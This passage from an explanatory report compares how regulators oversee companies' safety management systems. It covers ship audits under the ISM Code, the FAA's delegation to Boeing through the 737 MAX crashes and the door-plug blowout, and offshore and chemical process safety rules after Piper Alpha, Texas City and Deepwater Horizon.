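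The visits are short, and auditors sometimes combine the safety audit with security and labour checks, which leaves less time for each. They do not always ask for a drill, although many interviewees considered it one of the best ways to see whether a crew knows its procedures. Some societies accept weak evidence that a company has corrected a fault. Auditors began to audit ships remotely during the Covid pandemic, and most groups wanted remote audits to stop now that auditors can go on board again.

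One society told the panel that it could not lengthen its audits by itself, because competing societies would take advantage. Nearly all the groups agreed that the societies risk a conflict of interest, though a few said they had not experienced one. Flag states also compete for ships. One shipping company thought its auditors almost preferred not to report faults, for fear that the company would move its ships to another flag. The company had seen ships and offices pass a flag state's audit with no findings, then receive twenty within weeks from a port inspector or an oil company. Oil companies inspect the tankers they hire, partly because they do not trust the certificates. These accounts come from people with their own interests, and each group tended to find fault with another. A later section describes experiments in other industries that test the effect of payment more directly.

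Internal audits should catch faults before outsiders do, but most of the groups rated them poorly. One port inspector described finding a flawless internal audit report on a ship he was ready to detain. Some companies set a target of zero non-conformities, which gives the master a reason to argue with every finding, and the office learns less about its ships.

Port inspectors have difficulty confirming that a ship's safety management system has been fixed. If they detain a ship because its lifeboat engine will not start, they can return and watch someone start it. After a detention over the safety system, they receive a document saying that an auditor has checked the system again. One inspector called accepting this document an "act of trust".

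Port inspection records don't clearly show whether safety systems are improving. In the Tokyo region, the number of inspections that found a deficiency in the safety system fell from 2,329 in 2013 to 1,190 in 2023, while the total number of inspections was almost the same in both years. Systems may have improved, but inspectors detained 38 per cent of the ships with such deficiencies in 2023, up from 25 per cent in 2013, so inspectors may also have stopped citing the Code for minor faults. Detentions for any reason rose from 725 in 2022 to 1,334 in 2023, as port visits recovered from the pandemic. ABS's *Brief* (2026), the American Bureau of Shipping's summary of an IMO meeting, presents those two numbers as detentions for poor maintenance, but they are the totals for all detentions in the data that IMO's panel published.

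### The revision, and the shipowners' case

Norway proposed a comprehensive review of the Code in 2023, and IMO's member states waited for the panel's report before deciding. The panel recommended changes to both the Code and the guidelines for applying it, but the member states chose to revise only the guidelines. Work began at a meeting in July 2026 and is due to finish in 2028. ABS expects the first draft amendments at the next session, in the summer of 2027. DNV's *IMO III 12* (2026), another classification society's account of the same meeting, puts them one session later.

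The topics on the list include simpler manuals, the designated person's access to top management, fatigue, and a way for masters to report breaches outside the company. The guidelines may also call for management of change, a risk review before a company alters its equipment, staffing or procedures. According to DNV, the working group will also consider lessons from the Dali, the container ship that brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024.

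Shipowners support revising the guidelines but want the Code left unchanged. The International Chamber of Shipping (ICS), whose member associations represent over 80 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, set out its position before the meeting in *Proposals to improve the implementation of the ISM Code by Administrations* (2026). The paper reports that the member states widely consider the Code fit for purpose and see its implementation as the problem. ICS wants flag states to periodically check the societies that audit for them. It also wants auditors to confine themselves to what the Code explicitly requires, and to have more freedom to extend deadlines for internal audits and corrective actions.

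The panel's evidence partly supports this view. Most groups interviewed considered the Code clear and well framed. In the accident reports, crews often had a procedure and did not follow it, and rewriting the Code would not obviously change that. Companies also fear that a revision would fill the Code with detailed rules and take away the flexibility that makes it useful on very different ships.

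But "implementation" includes short visits by auditors whom the company pays, and ICS's draft sets no minimum length for an audit. The draft quotes the panel's recommendation on letting flag states use different societies for the safety audit and for other official checks, but offers no text to put it into effect. Limiting auditors to explicit requirements could make things worse in some cases. The Code does not mention hurricanes, so an auditor who asked El Faro's operator for a hurricane procedure would have had to argue from the general duty to assess all identified risks. A careful auditor could do that, but the company could easily reply that the Code does not explicitly require such a procedure.

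Some of the faults are in the Code itself. A shipowner can hand a ship to a management firm, which then holds the company certificate and carries the duties under the Code, but the owner may keep control of the budget. If the manager asks for a new lock on the bow doors and the owner refuses to pay, an auditor can record a non-conformity only against the manager. IMO's panel recommended requiring owners to provide enough money and staff for safe operation. This would require an amendment to the Code because new guidelines cannot impose it.

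## How does aviation oversee its companies' safety systems, and why did that fail at Boeing?

American aviation delegates its checks further than shipping does. The classification society that certifies a ship's safety system is a different company from the one that runs the ship, whereas Boeing's own employees do part of the regulator's work. Boeing also has a safety management system (SMS), which is separate from this delegation and has its own rules. Investigators examined both after crashes in 2018 and 2019 and the loss of a fuselage panel in flight in 2024.

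### The rules for airlines and manufacturers

The safety management standard in Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation applies to governments, so each country has to write its own rule for companies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its rule, Part 5, in 2015, following Annex 19. For the next nine years Part 5 covered only airlines, though companies that design and build aircraft could join a voluntary programme from 2017.

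Boeing had wanted safety management systems (SMS) to stay voluntary. When the FAA asked the industry about SMS rules in 2009, Boeing replied that it embraced the principles but expected the benefits to its own safety and compliance "to be small". It worried that new rules would disrupt safety systems that already worked. In 2015 it promised the FAA an SMS anyway, as part of a settlement of enforcement cases. This history appears in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which Congress ordered and a panel of outside experts and FAA officials finished in February 2024.

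In December 2020, after the two crashes, Congress directed the FAA to require an SMS from any manufacturer that holds both a type certificate, which approves a design, and a production certificate, which allows the company to build it. The FAA's resulting rule, *Safety Management Systems* (2024), took effect on 28 May 2024. Existing manufacturers had six months to submit a plan and have until 28 May 2027 to carry it out. AIN (2024), an aviation news service, reports that the rule covers 65 holders of design or production certificates. New Zealand, Japan and the European Union already had such requirements.

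The new rule obliges companies to warn one another of hazards, and the FAA explains its purpose with an example. A technician assembles aircraft without knowing that a tool is badly calibrated. Months later, an airline's pilots notice small, repeated problems with the flight controls and tell their managers, who report the hazard to the manufacturer. The manufacturer traces the problem to the tool, corrects the calibration, works out which other aircraft the tool may have affected and tells their operators what to fix. The rule works best for faults like this one, which appear gradually.

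The FAA estimated that the rule would cost $47.4 million a year but did not put a dollar value on its benefits. The estimate covers setting up and running the safety management systems, but not fixing the hazards companies find with them, a cost nobody can estimate in advance. The rule does not cover companies that only make parts, though they can stay in the voluntary programme, according to the FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* (2024).

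### Company employees who act for the regulator

Before an airliner can carry passengers, the FAA must approve the design and the production system, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. Congress has allowed the government to delegate such decisions since the 1920s. Under the current programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which began in 2009, the FAA authorises a unit inside a company to make some of these decisions on its behalf.

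Boeing's unit has over 1,000 members. Some approve designs and witness tests, and others inspect parts and aircraft. Suppose a design team has to show that a new cable layout meets the fire rules. The team writes up its evidence, and a unit member decides whether it is good enough. When she makes that decision, she represents the FAA, and the law treats her as distinct from Boeing. But she is still a Boeing employee, and if she says no, her colleagues' project may be late.

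The main argument for delegation is expertise. Javier de Luis, an aeronautics lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a member of the expert panel, told a Senate committee that some form of delegation is here to stay because the world's experts on a new technology work for the manufacturer. He said the FAA needs people who can talk to those experts and understand how their work affects safety. He had little reason to favor Boeing, since his sister died in one of the two crashes. His remarks appear in *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (Cantwell, 2024), a transcript of the committee chair's questions.

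The FAA has few people to do this. Its Boeing oversight office had 47 employees at the time of a 2021 government audit, according to World of Aviation. The count of Boeing's unit dates from about three years after that audit, but the unit was clearly many times larger than the office supervising it.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that dates from the 1960s. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people (AP, *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*, 2025). In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

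Boeing had used its delegated unit in certifying the aircraft. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) reported in February 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an existing model, and poor communication made certification less effective. The structure of the unit also did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

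Part of the problem was that Boeing employees withheld information. In a January 2021 agreement that deferred criminal prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. According to the agreement, they had learned that the software would also operate at low speeds and did not tell the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements. The pilot manuals then left out MCAS. A jury later acquitted the one pilot who stood trial.

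De Luis told the senators that if enough people had seen the design, somebody would have objected to a system that could crash the aircraft when a single sensor failed. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the hearing, replied that whistleblowers had warned of the danger and nobody had listened. If Cantwell is right, showing the design to more people would not have been enough.

Ending delegation would not have solved this either. The FAA has to know what a piece of software does before it can decide whether to review it itself or leave the review to the company, and it learns this largely from the company. If it believes MCAS is a minor addition, it will reasonably spend its engineers' time on something else.

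The timeline in DOT OIG (2020) shows that the FAA, Boeing and the inspector general's own office were all identifying problems with delegation under the ODA programme while the MAX was going through certification. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing exerted inappropriate influence even after the crashes, when the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure as part of the work to return the MAX to service.

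The FAA agreed to all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations in 2021. The public record of the audit lists two as still open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing designs. The FAA also stopped Boeing's unit from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022.

Boeing reorganised too. Its board set up a permanent safety committee in 2019, and the company opened a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up. It later appointed a chief aerospace safety officer, moved administration of the delegated unit away from the design engineers, and gave unit members an ombudsperson to consult. In 2020 the FAA accepted the SMS of Boeing's commercial aircraft division as meeting the intent of Part 5 and Annex 19.

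### A system that matched the standards on paper

The law of December 2020 also ordered an expert review of manufacturers with delegated authority to design and build large airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel first met in March 2023. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven staff surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with employees of Boeing and the FAA. They spoke to people at six Boeing sites, from line workers to a director.

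The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, most of them addressed to Boeing. Seven findings are on safety culture, eight on the SMS, seven on the delegated unit, and five on other matters, such as pilots' weak position in company decisions.

Boeing's written procedures reflected the international and American frameworks, but the FAA's expert panel thought their format was designed mainly to show compliance. The panel struggled to find any guidance that told ordinary employees what the system required of them. The documents also kept changing, and the only explanation for one revision of the main SMS manual was "Major Rewrite". Boeing counted how many people completed the SMS training but did not measure whether they had learned anything.

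De Luis compared this to teaching a child to drive with the statute book instead of the driver's manual. He told the Senate that panel members asked in every interview which safety measure the person was working towards, and that employees knew their production targets but could not name a safety target. Another panel member, Tracy Dillinger of NASA, said that in one survey 95 per cent of respondents did not know who the company's chief of safety was.

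The panel accepted that employees can work safely without knowing an executive's name or the phrase "safety management system", but it expected them to be aware of their role in the system. It found large gaps in that awareness, and employees in all kinds of jobs doubted that the system would last. Boeing was also running the system alongside its older safety processes to avoid disrupting them. This was consistent with what the company had said it wanted in 2009, but it left employees unsure which system counted.

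Fear of retaliation is harder to attribute to confusing documents. Employees did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, but reports made to managers did not consistently reach the SMS. Managers might also have to investigate complaints from employees in their own reporting line, whose pay and promotion they decided.

Members of the delegated unit had similar worries. The panel thought that moving the unit away from the design engineers had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some members said their bosses had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. Engineers in the unit had new supervisors on paper, but some still reported to their old ones. When the panel asked for measurements showing that the reforms worked, Boeing did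 not provide any.

Some of the pressure came through the FAA. Its staff described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegated unit member and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member who refuses to approve a design and then sees the regulator approve it has little reason to refuse next time.

The panel also found that product safety made up about 4 per cent of Boeing's annual bonus award for 2022. In August 2023 Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". Seven months earlier, the FAA had proposed requiring manufacturers to adopt a code of ethics stating that safety is the organisation's "highest priority". FAA's *Significant Part 5 Changes* shows that it has since adopted this requirement. The wording may not matter much to factory workers, but it is odd that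 Boeing stopped calling safety its top priority after the FAA had proposed requiring a similar statement.

The evidence has limits. The report mostly refers to "many" or "some" employees and seldom gives numbers. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's documents out of it, so outsiders cannot check how the panel interpreted them. One panel member managed the FAA office responsible for Boeing, though the panel still criticised the FAA. Some employees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded. If so, the fear of retaliation was probably worse than the report suggests.

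The panel gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan. The FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, cut this to 90 days, and Boeing delivered its plan on 30 May 2024 (DOT, 2024). By then an accident had made the matter more urgent.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board. About six minutes after take-off, at 14,830 feet, a door plug blew out of its left side. The plug is a panel, roughly 29 by 59 inches, that fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

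The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. The National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), traces their absence to Boeing's factory in Renton. Workers opened the plug there on 18 September 2023 to reach rivets that needed repair. Boeing's procedures required workers to record the removal and assigned particular technicians to open and close plugs. Nobody recorded the removal, and none of those technicians was at work when others closed the plug the next day. The plug then moved upwards a little on each flight until it came off.

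Boeing relied on the removal record to trigger a quality inspection, so without that record, no inspection took place. An auditor can spot a missing bow-door report by comparing the reports with the ferry's departures. But a door plug normally stays shut, so an auditor reading the removal records would have seen nothing wrong. To find the missing record, the auditor would have had to start from the rivet repair and ask how anyone had reached those rivets without opening the plug.

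The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* gives the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that factory workers needed to follow the removal process correctly every time. Boeing had repeatedly broken this process before the accident, and the NTSB said that both the company and the FAA should have seen the deficiencies. The report lists the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing factor.

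Boeing's SMS was still voluntary at the time of the accident. The board judged that for the previous two years the SMS had been inadequate, had lacked formal FAA oversight and had not found and reduced risks in advance. With a system that worked as Part 5 intends, Boeing would have treated the repeated failures to record removals as a hazard and investigated why they kept happening. Workers may not have known when they needed a record. The board told Boeing to write clearer guidance, train people in it regularly, find the root causes of such failures and check whether its corrections worked.

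The board wanted the FAA to be able to track recurring faults, including those in a particular manufacturing process, and to consider whether the previous year's corrections had worked before planning the next year's audits. It also recommended that the FAA keep audit and enforcement records for more than five years and make them available to inspectors. If a company breaks the same rule in 2017 and 2023, an inspector who sees only the 2023 case may treat it as new. The board also asked the FAA to convene another independent panel on Boeing's safety culture, little more than a year after the last one had reported.

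### More than 300 audits

FAA inspectors carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over the fiscal years 2021 to 2023, while the agency's policy required at least 18 a year, or 54 in total. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) explains why production problems persisted despite these audits.

Final assembly involves over 2,400 manufacturing processes for the 737 and over 4,400 for the 787. Most FAA audits look closely at one part, assembly or process. Even if every audit had covered a different assembly process and none had covered suppliers, inspectors would have needed more than sixty years to audit them all at that rate. The choice of what to audit therefore mattered far more than the number of audits.

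Inspectors mostly decided for themselves what to inspect, based on their experience and on what was happening in the factory that day. A senior FAA official said that new inspectors often have narrow backgrounds and choose the areas they know. Inspectors usually visited during the first shift from Monday to Friday, and rarely came unannounced. Boeing did some jobs, such as pressurising and moving aircraft, only on other shifts, and it could change its schedule without telling the inspectors.

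Boeing held data on which areas and shifts of the 787 factory had to redo the most work. The FAA's inspectors did not ask for the data when they assessed the factory's risks, and no rule required them to. Using it would have improved their assessments with little effort, since the data already existed.

The FAA's audit database recorded which process an inspector had examined only if the inspector found a non-conformity. The agency therefore could not tell how often a process passed. Ten findings about drilling might come from ten audits or a hundred, and an inspector planning the next visit could not tell which processes had never been examined. A second system, for following up non-conformities, could not track deadlines or identify repeat problems.

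The inspector general also found that the FAA had accepted Boeing's SMS in 2020 but had not assessed whether it was effective. The agency also had not set criteria for giving Boeing back the right to issue airworthiness certificates. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, FAA oversight officials asked their superiors in August 2023 to return that right, citing steady improvement in quality, although the agency's own data showed a decline. The inspector general found that the managers who made the request did not know about open investigations into whether Boeing was putting undue pressure on unit members. A month after the request, workers at Renton closed the door plug without its bolts.

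Boeing's chief financial officer admitted after the accident that the company had for years put "the movement of the airplane through the factory over getting it done right". Flying's *DOT Audit* reports that the FAA accepted all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations.

### Giving the certificates back

The FAA has since restored most of the authority it took from Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed the authorisation of Boeing's delegated unit for three years. From 29 September 2025 it let the unit issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA (2025) argued that this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and to check that employees could report problems without fear.

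In July 2026 Boeing regained the right to issue airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA returning ticketing authority to Boeing for 737 MAX, 787 planes*. The FAA (2026) said that production quality findings over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. The FAA had also capped MAX production at 38 a month after the door plug accident, and by July 2026 it had raised the cap to 47, according to Werner (2026), in *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe*.

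Alternating weeks between Boeing's unit and the FAA was a sensible way to test whether the unit was lenient, because a lenient unit should have reported fewer faults in its weeks than the FAA did in its own. Few regulators can compare their own staff so directly with the people they delegate to. But the FAA's announcement gives no figures, and the unit's members knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own staff.

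The test also covered only the last stage of production. The FAA had kept the right to issue every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate since November 2019, so it must have certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft with the bolts already missing. The cabin lining normally hides the bolts by that stage, so it makes little difference whether the inspector works for Boeing or for the government. This supports the FAA's decision to move inspectors to earlier stages, where they might see someone open a door plug. It is also a reason not to treat good results at the final check as evidence that the factory follows its procedures.

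Boeing got its authority back ten months before its SMS has to comply with Part 5. The FAA says it will closely observe the SMS and Boeing's safety culture. In 2024 the expert panel doubted whether the agency could do this effectively. It recommended a plan to prepare FAA engineers and inspectors for the work, and clear measures of whether a manufacturer's SMS is succeeding.

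## What did safety cases and process safety rules change in oil, gas and chemicals?

Boeing builds hundreds of nearly identical aircraft, so the FAA can approve a design once and then check each aircraft against it. Oil platforms and chemical plants are more often one of a kind, so a regulator that wants to approve them has to study each one. After a disaster in 1988, Britain decided to study and approve offshore oil and gas installations this way. The United States has one set of rules for refineries and chemical plants and another for offshore oil, and neither requires a regulator to approve the company's safety management system before work starts.

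All three regimes deal largely with process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. This is separate from preventing everyday injuries, such as falls and cuts, and a company can be good at one and bad at the other.

### Piper Alpha and the missing valve

In July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental Petroleum, killing 167 people (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the gas came from a pump that nobody should have started. Workers had removed the pump's pressure safety valve for checking and put a metal disc in its place (Press and Journal, *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*). The operators who started the pump did not know this.

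A permit-to-work system should prevent this kind of mistake. Before maintenance workers open equipment, they get a signed form describing the job and how they will isolate the equipment. The form stays in the control room, and nobody starts the equipment until the workers have signed off the job as finished. When the shift changes, the outgoing operators go through the open permits with their replacements. Both the permits and the handover failed on Piper Alpha.

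Cullen found that the permit system was inadequate and that people frequently ignored it, according to Energy Voice. Steve Rae, who worked on the platform, told a National Academies workshop that he would sometimes go to the control room to have a permit signed, find nobody there, and get a coffee while he waited. He also said that Occidental would normally have shut the platform for three to six weeks in summer to remove and test the safety valves. In 1988 it kept producing because demand for oil was high. With the platform running, operators had to rely almost entirely on the permits to know which equipment had been taken apart.

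Occidental audited its own safety, but the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Process Safety Thirty Years After Piper Alpha Disaster* lists ineffective safety audits among Cullen's criticisms of the company's management. A government inspector had also visited the platform only weeks before the explosion, but Cullen thought such visits were too superficial to test how a company managed safety. He told a conference in 2013 that he had expected the inquiry to be about hardware, but soon realised that safety management ran through everything (quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years*).

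### A case that the regulator has to accept

Cullen made 106 recommendations. Under the main one, as described in the government's statement to Parliament (Hansard), the operator would keep the primary responsibility for safety but would have to prepare a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator would continuously review. Britain put this into law in 1992. The system has force because the operator must submit the case for acceptance, a requirement set out in the Health and Safety Executive's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006).

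Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the operator of a new production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before starting up, unless the authority agrees to a shorter period. It may not start until the authority, made up of HSE and a government minister, has accepted the case. The operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and serious each one is, and chosen suitable measures to control them. It must also show that its management system covers contractors and includes adequate audits. Under these rules, Occidental would have had to explain in its safety case how its permits and handovers would stop a worker from starting a pump without its safety valve, and what would protect the crew if one did.

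The regulations allow one of the company's own employees to audit the management system, if that person is independent enough of it to be objective. But the company must have an independent verifier examine and test equipment that could cause a major accident, or that exists to prevent or limit one. The verifier may not review anything they were responsible for. The verifier also comments on the company's list of this equipment, and the company must record and consider any reservations before it submits the safety case. Wells have a similar independent examiner. Because the verifier reports to the company, the regulator may not learn about a disagreement unless it asks.

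Breaking these rules is an offence. If the authority decides that an operator can no longer meet its legal duties, it must immediately inform the body that grants oil licences. The operator also needs acceptance for any revision that materially changes the case, according to Oil & Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*. Platforms also change through corrosion and other ageing, and HSE's *Safety cases* lists separate guidance on taking this into account when a company reviews its case.

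The best feature of this system is probably its timing. Operators must also notify the British authority at the design stage, so it can raise a problem such as a weak fire wall before the platform is built. An auditor who finds the same problem on a working platform has to persuade the company to give up revenue while it rebuilds the wall. The authority's staff may still miss the problem, because they depend on the operator's own analysis.

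### Texas City and the injury rate

The American rule for refineries and chemical plants dates from 1992. It covers sites with more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals, and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the regulation's text in the government's online eCFR, leaves nearly all the writing to the employer.

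The employer first collects information about its chemicals and equipment. A team that includes at least one person with experience of the process then uses a recognised method to look for ways the process could go wrong. One such method is a hazard and operability study, in which the team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or reversed. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations, document what it did about them, and repeat the analysis at least every five years. Other parts of the rule cover written operating procedures, training, equipment inspection, permits for welding near the process, and management of change, which means reviewing the risks of an alteration before making it.

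The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the rule, does not have to approve any of this. The employer certifies at least every three years that it has evaluated its own compliance, as OSHA (1995) wrote in a letter to a chemical company. OSHAcademy's *Oil and Gas Safety Management*, a commercial training course, says that at least one knowledgeable person must lead the audit and that auditors should be impartial. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule for chemical accidents, and the June 2024 text in J. J. Keller's *Compliance audits* (2024) requires an outside auditor in some cases. Under OSHA's rule, a company can write, run and audit its own safety system without any outsider seeing the result until there is an inspection or an accident.

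On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a unit after maintenance. The level gauge gave a false reading and a high-level alarm did not sound. Flammable liquid escaped through an old vent stack that opened into the air, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers that BP had put close to the unit, although the process safety rule already required employers to consider the location of buildings in their hazard analyses.

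Two inquiries that reported in 2007 concluded that BP had taken low injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe, while its control of process hazards was poor. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, conducted one. A panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, conducted the other, which examined all five of BP's American refineries.

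Managers can easily mistake a falling injury rate for a falling risk of explosion, because the injury rate does measure part of safety and they can watch it improve. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers records 20 injuries a year. The managers buy better gloves and repair the stairs, and the number falls to ten. Meanwhile they postpone maintenance, and the annual chance of a major explosion rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Even then, 99 years out of 100 would pass without a major explosion, and judged by its injury rate the refinery would look twice as safe. BP also had more direct warnings at Texas City, where the Chemical Safety Board counted 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion.

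BP's audits did not correct the impression. The Baker panel found that they concentrated on whether the legally required programmes existed and paid too little attention to whether these worked. BP relied heavily on its own staff to do the audits, and was often slow to fix the problems they found. (A later section covers audits that similarly reassured the owner of Longford, an Australian gas plant.) OSHA did little checking either. According to the Chemical Safety Board, federal inspectors carried out only nine planned comprehensive process safety inspections between 1995 and 2005, none of them at a refinery.

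OSHA fined BP about $21 million in 2005 and proposed another $87 million in 2009, partly because BP had not made all the repairs it had promised. The fines were large by OSHA's standards, but the threat of a fine probably did little to encourage maintenance before the explosion because inspections were so rare. The industry did change its measurements in 2010, when its trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, published a standard for counting leaks and other process failures separately from injuries.

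### Deepwater Horizon and the outside auditor

OSHA's process safety rule does not cover oil and gas drilling. The offshore regulator, then called the Minerals Management Service (MMS), began considering its own management rule in 2006. In 2009 it proposed requiring four elements that its accident investigations had pointed to: hazard analysis, management of change, operating procedures, and upkeep of critical equipment. Companies and other commenters did not want the agency to approve operators' plans. They argued, according to MMS's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems for Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas*, that it might lack the staff and expertise to review at least one plan for every operator.

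In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded, killing 11 people (Safety+Health, *Final rule requires oil rig safety management systems*). The well then poured oil into the sea for nearly three months. The crew had accepted a pressure test result that should have shown them the well was not sealed. Managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

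BOEMRE, the agency's short-lived successor, issued the government's rule that October. *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) made all thirteen elements of an industry standard compulsory. The original audit clause, which the National Academies reprinted, let companies audit with their own qualified staff. A 2013 revision added four more elements. One gives every worker the authority to stop a job that poses an imminent danger, and another requires that everyone on board know who has the final say. Since June 2015 an accredited outside firm has had to lead each audit, according to Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*.

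eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* currently requires companies to have an audit every three years. At least 30 days before the audit, the company must send its plan to the current regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which can change the list of facilities to visit. The audit leader must have no connection with the company, but the other team members can be company employees. Within 60 days after the audit ends, the company must send BSEE the findings and a corrective action plan that names the person responsible for each action. BSEE can reject a plan that does not address the findings, and can order another audit at the company's expense. For exploratory drilling in the Arctic, audits are annual and cover every facility, and BSEE may shut down operations if it is not satisfied with the corrections.

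| | British offshore safety case | US process safety rule | US offshore rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the system? | The operator | The employer | The operator |
| Who approves it before work starts? | The offshore safety authority | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who audits it? | Someone independent of the system, possibly an employee; a separate verifier examines critical equipment | Usually the employer's own people, every three years | An outside firm leads and the operator's staff may join, every three years |
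| What can happen if the company fails? | It cannot start; later, prosecution | Citations and fines | Citations, fines, or loss of the right to operate |

### What the offshore audits found

BSEE publishes more about its audits than most regulators do. BSEE (2024) analysed 50 audit reports from late 2020 to late 2023, the fourth round of audits since the rule took effect. The average number of deficiencies per audit had fallen from 9.4 in the second round to 7.8. All of that improvement came in twelve of the seventeen elements, where the average fell from 4.8 to 2.9. In the other five, it went from 4.7 to 4.9.

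Four of the five that did not improve are the ones the government singled out in 2009 because they were repeatedly involved in accidents. The fifth is safe work practices, such as permits for welding. Most companies had written procedures for these, but auditors found workers who did not follow them and critical equipment that nobody had inspected. BSEE said progress had stalled and partly blamed its own rule for concentrating on documents.

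The companies' fixes were often superficial. When auditors found lifting slings with unreadable labels, one company removed the slings. Another company emailed its accident investigators to remind them to include corrective actions in their reports. In the five weak elements, only 5 to 10 per cent of the proposed actions were meant to check whether a procedure kept working. Three audits found that companies had not fixed problems from earlier audits, despite having had time to.

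BSEE also had doubts about some of the auditors' praise. Some auditors repeated very similar compliments in many of their reports, most often about the commitment of the company's leaders. The companies choose and pay these auditors, which could explain the vague praise, but haste could explain it equally well.

Audit coverage of drilling rigs is low, although the loss of a rig led to the rule. Auditors visit a company's offices and 15 per cent of its facilities. They have now visited most deepwater production platforms, but of the 48 rigs active in early 2023, 24 had never been audited and only 13 had been included in the latest round. Rigs work on short contracts, and companies argue that a newly arrived rig has no records worth auditing and that auditing one about to leave is pointless. BSEE can change the list of facilities to be audited, but it suspects that the rule does not allow it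 to require the inclusion of a rig.

BSEE reports an average of 9.5 deficiencies per audit for deepwater companies, 11.5 for the others and 7.8 overall. An overall average cannot be lower than both group averages, so at least one figure must be wrong unless BSEE counted deficiencies differently. This makes the comparison between the two groups too unreliable to use. The finding about rigs is much more reliable because it rests on a simple count.

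A National Academies committee warned in 2012 that a regulator cannot create a culture of safety by inspection or audit. It recommended combining audits with inspections, performance indicators and a channel for whistleblowers. A second committee found in 2023 that the industry had become better at managing the risk of a major accident since 2010, but that progress was uneven. A later section covers the statistical question of whether the rule itself reduced accidents.

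BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists a planned proposal to replace the industry standard behind the rule with its 2019 edition, which puts more weight on managing risk, and to set new audit requirements. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) updated many of the industry standards that its regulations cite, but in August 2026 the management rule still cited this one by the older edition's title. The companies may therefore be working to a better standard than the one their auditors must use.

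### Nimrod and the argument that an old aircraft was safe

American regulators may be too far from companies' plans, whereas the British approach is to make the company argue that its operations are safe and have somebody examine the argument. The Royal Air Force had a safety case of this kind for the Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft that had been in service for more than 30 years. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe.

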